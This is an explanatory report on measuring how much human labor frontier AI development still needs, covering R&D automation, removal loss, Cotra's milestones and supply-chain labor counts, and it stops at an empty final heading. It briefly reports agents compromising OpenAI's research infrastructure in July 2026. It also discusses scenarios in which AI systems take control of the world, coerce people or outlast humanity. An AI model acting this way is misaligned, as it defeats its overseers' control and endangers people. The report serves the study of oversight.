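# Measuring How Much Human Labor Is Still Needed to Produce the Next Generation of AI

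## How an AI generation is made and why its human labor is counted

An AI generation is a new frontier model, or a family of models that a company releases together, along with the chips, data, research, testing and deployment that produce it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, summarize documents and solve scientific problems without a separate program for each job. The people who work on each generation range from chip factory technicians to researchers who choose which experiments to run. As recently as 2023, people did almost all of the work. AI systems now do a growing part of it, especially the programming, and companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much still depends on people.

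### From chips to a finished model

Production begins with hardware. Engineers design specialized processors, factory technicians manufacture them, and construction crews and electricians build the data centers that house them. Companies need the processing power of these chips, called compute, to train models, run experiments and run the finished models for users. Some companies train on their own chips, and others rent from specialized providers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

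A model learns from examples that people have to assemble. Developers and data workers collect text, images and audio, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. Data workers also label examples by hand. All this can take a great deal of labor, and much of it is done across borders, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* lists labor costs and contracting rules among the things that affect this stage.

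Researchers meanwhile look for ways to make the next model better than the last. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026), an account of how the company uses its own models, describes how an idea reaches a core training run. Researchers write tests to judge whether the idea helps, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behavior, and then merge the successful ideas into the run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, so a step that takes few hours may still determine how fast the whole process goes.

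The main training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. The people involved are mostly engineers, who spread the work across machines, watch for signs of failure and step in when something goes wrong. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs further training before it suits a particular use.

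That later training, called post-training, takes less compute and far more labor. In one method, developers train the model further on a dataset chosen for a particular skill. In another, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. A third method needs less human judgment, because software can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. Developers also increasingly use synthetic data, which software generates, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that this has made post-training less labor-intensive. Post-training can therefore need less human labor even if no AI system takes over a researcher's job.

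Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Company staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do and try to provoke dangerous behavior. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and a filter for harmful content. Company leaders decide whether to release the product. After release, staff watch how it performs, collect complaints and update it.

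In practice these stages overlap, and a company can put a model to work on its own premises before any customer sees it.

### When the model joins the work

AI R&D is the research and engineering by which people and machines design, train and improve AI models, including safety work. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of it. Chan and colleagues define the term to cover both a researcher who asks a chatbot for hypotheses and a team of artificial researchers that handles everything from the idea to the analysis, so readers can infer little from the word "automated" alone about how much people still do.

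Most of the recent change has come from agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff came to rely on them. Until 2023, employees wrote their code themselves. They then began asking chatbots for short snippets and pasting these into their files. From 2025, agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they could run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

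An April 2026 experiment shows how people and agents can divide a research project. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The human part had shrunk to setting the task on a problem with a clear score, which much of AI research lacks.

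Agents of this kind create a feedback loop. A company trains a model, and its researchers use it as an agent to write code, run experiments and find improvements, which the company builds into the next model. If the next model is a better agent, the following round of research goes faster. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a small sign of this loop. OpenAI staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pre-training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence comes from interviews and can't be turned into a percentage, but it suggests that the human contribution can change from one model to the next.

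How much speed the loop adds depends on what remains slow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI cuts 90 of them to almost nothing while the other ten stay as they were. The project now runs about ten times faster, and improving the automated part further would barely help. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when its model Claude produced more code and human review became a bottleneck. Compute can be a bottleneck too, since an idea that takes a minute to write down may need weeks on scarce chips to test.

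Recursive self-improvement is the most advanced stage of this development, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can develop its successor fully autonomously, whereas Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* allows "minimal human guidance". Even a few people may matter a great deal if they can stop the process. Both Axios and Anthropic put full recursive self-improvement in the future. OpenAI's stated target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that still works under human supervision.

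### Why anyone would count the human part

A falling need for human labor may be an early sign that AI progress is about to speed up. People work limited hours, and a company needs months or years to recruit and train more of them. Copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel, day and night, as long as there was enough compute to run them. Wherever human work limits the speed of progress, replacing it removes that limit, and the change might be visible in a count of human labor before more capable models appear. The sign could also be misleading, because a shortage of chips or electricity might still keep progress slow.

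Faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, but Chan and colleagues worry that safety and social adaptation would lag behind. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so AI systems may be slower to improve it. Governments and displaced workers need years to adapt, however fast AI research moves.

Counting human labor can also show whether people still understand and steer development. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the R&D process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's work for errors. They call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the oversight gap. Automation can narrow or widen this gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. But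 agents also produce more code and experiments than people can read, and researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If total human hours fall, oversight may have improved if the lost hours were spent writing routine code, but it has probably got worse if they were spent on review. The count therefore has to separate these two kinds of work to show how oversight has changed.

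Counting human labor also helps show how far AI systems could carry on without people. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. One obstacle to such scenarios is that AI systems rely on people to make chips, repair cooling systems and keep the power on. As long as they do, people can stop them by stopping work, even if agents take over every research task in the laboratory. A measurement that covers only researchers would miss this dependence, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed milestones that address the problem. The physical stages may also limit progress. Anthropic names chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid as possible constraints.

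The last concern is that power could be concentrated in fewer people. Chan and colleagues warn that if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of individuals with few checks on them could decide whether to build and deploy dangerous capabilities. A company that depends on a large staff needs its cooperation, because employees can hinder a project by objecting to it, refusing to work on it or resigning. They have less leverage when agents can do the same work. Measuring total hours would miss this change, since ten people working full time supply as much labor as forty working quarter time. One has to count the people involved and find out which of them have a say in decisions.

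### Where things stand in late 2026

AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, including more than 80% of what Anthropic merged into its codebase in May. It is less consistent at other parts of the work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of the training-run checks researchers give them but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI also found that, over roughly the first half of the year, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

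People still set the priorities and decide on training and release. OpenAI says this of its own practice and adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That small fraction is weaker evidence of human direction than it looks, because plans are much shorter than programs. Companies' decisions to delay their own work are stronger evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its staff shut down the service that training ran on and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, on the newest models meant for release. Later that year, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei explaining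 that the company first wanted better security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and that no incident had forced the delay. Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, as had OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

People now do little of the work in some steps but remain decisive in others, and a single percentage would hide this difference. A usable measurement requires first choosing what to measure, which could be hours, wages, tasks or the output that would be lost if people stopped working. These quantities can move in different directions. For example, an engineer who approves a release in five minutes adds almost nothing to the total hours, but the release can't happen without that approval.

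Human labor has to be counted stage by stage because each stage leaves different records: payrolls and construction contracts for a data center, piece-rate payments for data workers, and software logs for researchers. The results then need to be checked against the actual pace of progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

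It is also hard to get figures that outsiders can trust, because companies hold most of the records. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the public knows little about the systems companies use only internally. Once trustworthy figures exist, companies and governments can decide how to respond, including whether to set a trigger, a measured level agreed in advance at which they must act.

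## What it means for human labor to be necessary

A company's announcement that people now do 5% of the work on its next model could be read in three ways. It could mean that staff pay is 5% of the research budget, which is the human share of cost (the share of hours is a similar measure). It could mean that people still carry out one research task in twenty, which is the share of tasks that people do. Many readers would conclude that the company could manage almost as well without its staff, but that depends on the removal loss, which is the fraction of output that would be lost if people stopped working while everything else stayed in place. The same project can score 5% on one of these measures and 100% on another.

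### Three quantities and their formulas

The human share of cost is the easiest to calculate:

human share of cost = W / (W + A)

Here W is what the company pays people for the work, and A is what it spends on AI systems and on the compute and equipment they use. The human share of hours has the same form, H / (H + M), where H is the hours people work and M is the hours credited to machines. Timesheets record H, but M is ambiguous. If an agent finishes in one hour a job that would take a person ten, M could be one hour of running time or ten hours of human-equivalent work.

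For tasks, the formula is a simple count:

human share of tasks = N / T

If T is the number of tasks in the project and N is the number that people do, the human share is N/T. This share depends on how the project is divided into tasks. Suppose AI writes the code and people choose the experiment. If "write the code" is split into twenty small tasks while "choose the experiment" stays whole, the human share falls without any change in who does what. Weighting the tasks by importance helps, but the weights are a matter of judgment, which is a difficulty for anyone who rates research tasks by how much AI does.

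Removal loss compares two outputs:

removal loss = 1 − Y₀ / Y₁

Y₁ is what a stage produces with people, and Y₀ is what it would produce over the same period without them. Output could be working chips for a chip factory, or progress on a set of capability tests for a research laboratory. The loss is the share of Y₁ that disappears without people, from zero if they add nothing to 100% if all work stops. Payroll and software logs don't contain Y₀, so researchers have to estimate it. The losses from removing each person separately can't be added together. If a release needs ten people's signatures, removing any one of them causes a 100% loss.

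Of these quantities, the share of tasks is the most useful for judging how fast research could go. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory's research budget, divided between machines and people. In one example, machines start with a third of the spending, and slow tasks hold back fast ones fairly strongly. If AI then takes over a quarter of the tasks people do, progress can speed up at most fourfold, however capable the AI is. If it takes over nine-tenths of them, the limit is 225-fold. The cost share matters for small changes. When machines account for a third of spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1%.

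Hours are a better measure of oversight than removal loss, provided the count separates review from routine work. Removal loss shows whether people could halt a project by stopping work, but not whether they understand it. For example, the only technician who knows how to restart a cooling pump can stop a training run without knowing what the model is learning. For independence from people, removal loss is the right quantity to measure, and the other two are at best indirect evidence of it.

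### Amdahl's law and the last tenth of the work

These measures come apart even in a very simple project. Imagine one that takes a person 100 hours, in steps that have to follow one another. An AI system takes over 90 of those hours and works ten times faster. Its steps now take nine hours, people still need ten for theirs, and the project finishes in 19. Amdahl's law puts this into a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

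The symbol p stands for the fraction of the original time that AI takes over, and k for how many times faster AI does that part. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the project goes about 5.3 times faster (1 / 0.19).

People account for ten of the remaining 19 hours, or 53%. The human share falls to 10% if the AI is credited with the 90 hours a person would have needed to do its work. The removal loss is 100% either way, because the project can't finish if nobody does the human steps.

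If the AI were 100 times faster than a person, the project would take 10.9 hours and the human share of that time would rise to 92%, although nobody would work any longer. Someone who tracked only this share might conclude that automation had declined when the AI had improved.

Real laboratories avoid part of this limit by running projects in parallel. While agents work on one experiment, a researcher can review another. With enough agents, a fully occupied person in the example could complete ten projects in the time that one used to take, even though each project still takes 19 hours from start to finish. The number of completed projects is then limited by the ten human hours each one requires, and the laboratory can only increase it by hiring more people or removing human steps.

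### Why a small share can still be indispensable

In the Amdahl example, AI can't do the human steps at all. Often it could do them, only worse, and then removal loss depends on how well it substitutes for people. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The constant-elasticity version for two inputs is:

Y = (aK^r + bL^r)^(1/r), with r = (e − 1) / e

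Y is output, K is the AI inputs (agents and the compute they run on), L is human work, and a and b are fixed weights. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how readily AI and people replace each other. If human work becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, a cost-conscious company raises its ratio of AI to human work by e percent. The exponent r is e rewritten to suit the formula.

Suppose the company pays each input what its last unit adds to output. The human cost share, s, is then the human term bL^r divided by the whole bracket. Now take away all the people and hold the AI inputs fixed. If e is above 1, the human term drops to zero and a fraction 1 − s of the bracket remains, so that:

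Y₀ / Y₁ = (1 − s)^(1/r)

removal loss = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/r)

With s at 5% and e at 2, r is one half and 1/r is 2. Output falls to 0.95 squared, or about 90% of the original, so the removal loss is about 10%. This is about twice the cost share because the wage for every hour of human work reflects only what the last hour adds, while removing everyone also removes the earlier hours, which went to the most valuable work. The removal loss would equal the cost share only if people and AI were perfect substitutes.

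| Elasticity of substitution (e) | Removal loss if people are 5% of cost | If 20% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 24% | 58% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row holds for any human share above zero. When e is exactly 1, the production function becomes a product of its inputs, so output is zero if human work is zero. When e is below 1, r is negative, so the human term grows without limit as human work shrinks toward zero, and raising the bracket to a negative power brings output to zero. A 5% cost share is therefore compatible with a removal loss of 6% or of 100%, and an outsider can't tell which from the budget alone.

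To estimate e for research, Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found elasticities below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. Amdahl's law also corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. But the study compared the contributions of human team members, so we can't infer from it how well an agent would substitute for one of them.

The elasticity of substitution also depends on what is replacing what. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task made of two sub-tasks, which could be writing an experiment's code and judging whether its result is sound. Within each sub-task, machines can replace people fairly well, with an elasticity above 1. There is little substitution between the sub-tasks, because extra code can't make up for a missing judgment. People therefore remain essential as long as only they can do one of the sub-tasks.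 Once machines can do both, output continues without people, and the removal loss falls below 100%. The elasticity for the whole project, e, can thus change when AI learns to do the last sub-task that required people, so a projection of e from past data would be wrong just when people stop being essential.

### Why the remaining human work can gain value

A bottleneck also affects prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, simulates an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but labor still ends up with around two-thirds of all income, because automated tasks become cheap while the tasks people keep are essential and stay expensive. Each newly automated task shifts spending towards machines, and each fall in the price of machine work shifts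 it back towards people. The net effect depends on how fast each happens, and the economists acknowledge that they don't know enough to predict it.

Farming has already gone through a similar change. Benjamin Jones (2026) points out in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that agriculture employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today, yet labor still receives about two-thirds of national income. Corn costs about ten cents a pound at the farm gate, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shelf-stacking, which no machine has automated to the extent that the combine harvester automated the harvest.

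The same thing can happen inside a research budget. In Jones's model of research, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, the human cost share depends on two numbers:

human share of cost = (1 − g) / ((1 − g) + g / √C)

g is the share of tasks that machines do, and C is how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks (g = 0.9) and people do the other 10%. If machines and people cost the same for the same work (C = 1), people receive 10% of the spending. If machines are 100 times cheaper, people receive 53%, and if they are 10,000 times cheaper, 92%. When too little work on one task limits the value of work on the others, as in this example, the human share of cost can't fall below the human share of tasks, and it may be far above it.

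Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider work in which the quality of every task multiplies the quality of the rest, so that one bad step spoils the product. (The name comes from the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.) A worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, which raises the value of the whole. Labor income can therefore rise while automation is only partial. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, averaging how exposed each task is to automation overstates how many people will be displaced. In AI research, a plausible example is an engineer who no longer writes routine code and spends the day checking a training plan.

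All this lasts only while machines can't do some of the tasks. In Growiec's model, the human share of income climbs towards 100% under partial automation and falls towards zero once machines can do every sub-task. Aghion and colleagues find a similar threshold for research speed. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1, growth becomes explosive only when machines can do all of them. At exactly 1, growth becomes explosive once enough of them are automated, and above 1 "researchers are not a necessary input". Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example of a task that still needs people: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people decide which matrix to invert.

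This means that the human share of a frontier AI company's costs could stay high, or even rise, until the company no longer needs its researchers. The theory gives no reason to expect a steady decline, which would be easier to interpret.

### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organization METR, bases her milestones on removal loss. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she observes that in every major sector of the economy, removing the people has always meant losing 100% of output. Modern farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yield without tractors, but with tractors and no people they would grow nothing. The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to far more than 100% because each makes the other more productive.

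A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss from removing people first drops below 100%, meaning that machines can barely produce something by themselves. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best defer to the computer on every move. Cotra applies the three levels to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories, their equipment, power plants and everything else that AI systems need to exist and run.

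Cotra defines "full automation" of AI research as a point a little beyond parity. AI research counts as fully automated when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold fairly arbitrary.

If AI and people are the only inputs, the constant-elasticity formula relates these levels to people's share of the cost. Parity comes when people account for half the cost, at any elasticity above 1. Cotra's 25% threshold is more demanding. It requires people to account for less than about 13% of the cost at an elasticity of 2, and less than about 6% at 1.25. At an elasticity of 1 or below, no human share above zero is small enough. The formula can't produce supremacy, because it assumes that adding a person never reduces output. Supremacy requires something the formula leaves out, such as the time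 agents would lose waiting for people to answer.

In 2026 Cotra thought that AI was very close to adequacy at AI research but probably not there. She expected that agents left entirely alone would get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that they had already passed the milestone. She roughly expects research adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year, around 2031. Progress speeds up near the end of her forecast because the AI workforce at parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need, so the three production milestones would mainly depend on deploying AI widely and building enough robots.

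The end point for independence from people is what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population. She defined it in the January 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, with the machinery that sustains them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human dropped dead. The systems would have to keep the power on, replace worn-out equipment, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build data centers to hold them. This requires more than production adequacy, since a chip industry could run without people and still make too few chips to replace the ones that fail, but much less than production supremacy. AI and robots would also have to be at work throughout the supply chain before the people disappeared, not just be capable of the work. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

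The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gave a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee has reported on delivery robots and self-driving cars, and in his experience physical machines take years to spread even after they work. Today's humanoid robots lack the touch and dexterity of a human hand, and he expects them to break down too often to be worth their cost. Cotra replied that the robots' main weakness is probably in their "brains", which are improving quickly. Much of the 40-year gap between their estimates comes from that disagreement and from another about whether AI far more intelligent than people could find a way to do without robots.

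Cotra and Lee were closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone, in which AI systems still need human physical labor but no longer need human expertise. Cotra imagined a thousand unskilled workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee thought such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would need tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered over the whole world. In both versions the removal loss would still be 100%, but the AI could replace any particular worker more easily, so each worker would have less bargaining power.

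Cotra also concedes that AI systems wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to do great harm. They could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people went on doing essential physical work, and they might manipulate or coerce people into building whatever they still lacked. AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but she argues that developers shouldn't wait for that point before adopting safety measures. A removal loss of 100% in chip production therefore shows that AI systems need people, but it doesn't guarantee that those people are in charge.

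### Problems with the removal test

No company will dismiss its researchers to find out how much it needs them. Cotra expects adequacy to go unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to agents that could barely do it. She also expects a period in which people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how irreplaceable they are.

An experiment can also remove people from only part of the work. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with research agents removed people from the middle of a project but left them to choose the problem and write the scoring rules. Another approach is to ask managers what they would choose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its "Automated Coder" milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is close to parity for a single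 kind of work. Managers can say which they would choose without firing anyone, but they would be guessing about a situation that has never happened.

The choice of output is a more serious problem, at least for oversight. Cotra's 25% test counts progress on benchmarks. A reviewer who holds back a dangerous experiment adds nothing to that progress and may well slow it. If a company removed all such reviewers, its measured output could rise, and its AI research would look closer to supremacy. Including safety in the definition of output would require someone to decide how much a prevented accident is worth. It is simpler to count separately the people who review and approve work, and not to treat a low removal loss as a sign that a company can do without them.

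New tasks also complicate the measurement. Aghion and colleagues discuss the possibility that people invent tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, in which case the automated fraction never changes. Benjamin Jones expects laboratories to add verification tasks wherever mistakes are costly, and some of that checking would fall to people. A list of research tasks drawn up in 2023 would have had no entry for supervising a team of agents. The human share measured against that list could fall to almost nothing while researchers were as busy as ever. Updating the list every year fixes this but makes the years hard to compare, so it would be sensible to publish figures for both the fixed list and the updated one. Growiec cautions that new tasks protect human work only if machines can't do them from the start.

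Finally, removal loss depends on how long people are away. If every researcher stayed home for a day, training runs would continue and agents would finish the jobs in their queues, so the loss might be close to zero. After a month it might be nearly total, if Cotra is right that agents get stuck. Over several years it could fall if the company reorganized its work around what agents can do, or rise if the equipment wore out with nobody to repair it.

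Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Intelligent replacements would be available immediately, but they would lack the unwritten knowledge that thousands of specialists have about particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, since doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She therefore expects the loss to be temporary.

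## Counting the people behind chips, data centers and power

Few of the specialists in Lee's thought experiment work for an AI company, so counting an AI company's staff would miss most of them. Embodied labor is all the human work behind a product, including the work that goes into its parts, machines and energy. Counting the embodied labor in compute gives the hours of human work behind the physical side of an AI generation. It also shows how much human work would remain if one factory in the supply chain no longer needed staff.

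### Deciding whose work counts

The count is made per AI generation, but chips rarely serve only one. The same processors may train a model, run the previous one for customers and later test the next. The simplest solution is to divide the labor behind each chip by use, so that a generation that occupies the chip for a tenth of its working life is assigned a tenth of that labor. Separate totals for making a model and for running it after release are also useful, because the labor needed to run it depends mostly on how many people use it.

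Direct labor is the hours people work at the stage itself. For compute, this means the hours of chip designers, factory technicians, memory makers, equipment builders, server assemblers, construction crews, data center staff, and the people who run power plants and grids. The count should include contractors, although company headcounts usually leave them out. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, relied on more than 1,800 outside security personnel in 2025.

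The labor of building a chip factory should be spread over all the chips it will make, because the builders finish before production starts. Suppose crews spend 20 million hours on a factory that will process 500,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a year for 20 years. Construction then adds two hours to each of the ten million wafers. Counting all the hours in the years of construction would instead make chips seem to need a lot of labor during a building boom and very little afterward. The industry is in such a boom now. In 2025, TSMC started building a third factory in Arizona and a second in Kumamoto, Japan.

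How long a machine will last is partly a guess. ASML (2026), the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, sold 27 used machines in 2025 alongside 300 new ones, so some machines are still useful after their first owner no longer needs them. Research hours also need to be spread out. ASML worked on its newest type of lithography machine for almost ten years before delivering the first one that met the full specification, and those hours should be divided among all the machines of that type it will ever sell.

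The last decision is how to divide a factory's labor among its customers. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. High-performance computing brought in 58% of its revenue, but that category includes PCs, tablets and game consoles as well as AI servers. Dividing labor by revenue overstates AI chips' share if they sell at a higher markup than other chips, while dividing it by wafer count understates their share if they go through more processing steps. Staff and machine hours per product would be a better basis, but only the factory has those records.

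### Adding the labor in the inputs

A chip factory buys lithography machines, the machines contain chips, and making those chips took other machines. Anyone who tries to list the labor one supplier at a time will go round this loop forever. The economist Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis solves the whole loop at once. It starts from a table, A, in which each entry gives the dollars' worth of one industry's product that another industry uses up to make a dollar of its own. If l is the list of direct hours per $1,000 of output in each industry, and t the list of total hours, then:

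t = l + tA

In words, the total labor in a product is the direct labor plus the total labor in everything used to make it. Solving for t gives:

t = l(I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse of I − A equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, so it adds up the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and every earlier round. The sum is finite as long as the industries together produce more than they use up.

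Two industries are enough to see how this works. Chips need 2 hours of direct labor per $1,000 of output, plus $0.20 of equipment per dollar. Equipment needs 4 hours per $1,000, plus $0.10 of chips per dollar. If c and e are the total hours per $1,000 of chips and equipment:

c = 2 + 0.20e

e = 4 + 0.10c

The solution is c = 2.86 and e = 4.29. Producing $1,000 of chips takes 2.86 hours of labor: 2 in the chip factory, 0.8 in the factory that makes its equipment, 0.04 making the chips inside that equipment, and about 0.02 in all earlier rounds.

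If machines took over every job in the chip industry, the 2 in the first equation would become zero, and c would fall to 0.82 hours per $1,000 of chips, or 29% of what it was. All of that remaining work would be done at equipment makers. The true figure would probably be higher, because the machines that replaced the staff are equipment too. If the chip industry then needed $0.30 of equipment per dollar of output instead of $0.20, c would be 1.24 hours, or 43% of the original. A count limited to chip factories would fall to zero in both cases.

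These percentages compare hours before and after automation. They don't measure the removal loss, which could be 100% in the automated factory if its machines would soon stop without people to supply spare parts.

Real tables need two corrections. National accounts usually treat a new factory or machine as a final purchase, like a household's new car, so the analyst has to add each year's wear to A. The method also assumes that every dollar of an industry's output contains the same amount of labor, which is a weak assumption for AI chips because their prices include large profits. NVIDIA (2026), which designs the most widely used AI chips, reported a gross margin of 71% for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so the direct cost of its products was 29% of what customers paid. Multiplying NVIDIA's sales by an average number of hours per dollar would count some of that profit as work.

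### Staff and output at four companies

Company reports have more recent figures than national tables. The table below covers four firms at different points in the chain. ASML builds chipmaking machines, TSMC manufactures processors, SK hynix makes the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors, and NVIDIA designs chips. The staff figures come from TSMC, ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* and, for SK hynix, Financial News (2026). TSMC's revenue in dollars comes from Manufacturing Dive, and SK hynix's revenue comes from SK hynix (2026). The last column assumes each person works 2,000 hours a year and converts revenue at 1,400 won or €0.88 to the dollar.

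| Company | Staff | Revenue in latest full year | Direct hours per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | over 44,000 | €32.7 billion | 2.4 |
| TSMC | 90,557 | $122.4 billion | 1.5 |
| SK hynix | about 34,500 | 97.1 trillion won | 1.0 |
| NVIDIA | 42,000 | $215.9 billion | 0.4 |

NVIDIA's figure is low partly because its prices are high and other companies manufacture what it sells. Together the four companies employ about 211,000 people. Their revenues can't be added in the same way, because NVIDIA's sales already include what it pays its suppliers.

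Measuring labor hours per physical unit avoids the problem of prices. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives its 2025 shipments as 15.0 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers, which works out to about 12 hours of TSMC labor per wafer. This approach fails for ASML because its machines differ too much. ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, down from 418 the year before, while its revenue rose by 16%. Hours per machine must have gone up, but customers bought a costlier mix of machines, and ASML also earned a quarter of its revenue from servicing and upgrading machines sold earlier.

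### Why headcount can rise while each chip takes less labor

Headcount is the labor per unit multiplied by the number of units. TSMC's staff grew by 8%, or 6,700 people, in 2025, while its wafer shipments grew by 16%. Labor per wafer therefore fell by about 7%, from 13 hours to 12. Someone who looked only at headcount might have concluded that automation had stalled.

Staffing per wafer fell more among technicians than among professionals. The number of technicians rose by only 2%, so there were 12% fewer of them per wafer, while the number of professionals, including engineers, rose by 10%. Automating routine factory work would produce this pattern, but a factory running closer to full capacity also needs fewer technicians per wafer, even without new automation.

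Labor per unit of compute falls faster still, because each new generation provides more compute per chip. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would supply the same processing power. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Broadcom's shipments of chips for Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Compute per chip therefore grew by about a fifth.

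Faster equipment has a similar effect. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the current model of its main extreme-ultraviolet machine processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one. If the crew stays the same size, the operating labor per exposure falls by 30%, although nobody's job has been automated.

Measuring this decline by a company's total headcount can overstate it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 2.7 times as much new compute was installed in 2025 as in 2024. TSMC's staff grew by 8%, so its labor per unit of compute appears to have fallen by 60%. But TSMC almost certainly moved staff from other products to AI chips. If the share of its staff working on AI chips rose by half, labor per unit of compute fell by only 40%.

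Hiring and revenue can both be misleading measures of how much labor chip production needs. SK hynix hired 3,201 people in 2025, up from 942 the year before, according to Financial News' *SK Hynix has a turnover rate of 0.9% despite hiring 3,200 people* (2026). Its workforce grew by only 6.7%, while its sales grew by more than 36%. High prices may account for much of this apparent gain in productivity, since operating profit was nearly half of revenue. The number of memory chips shipped would show how much of the gain came from prices.

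### A rough estimate of labor per unit of compute

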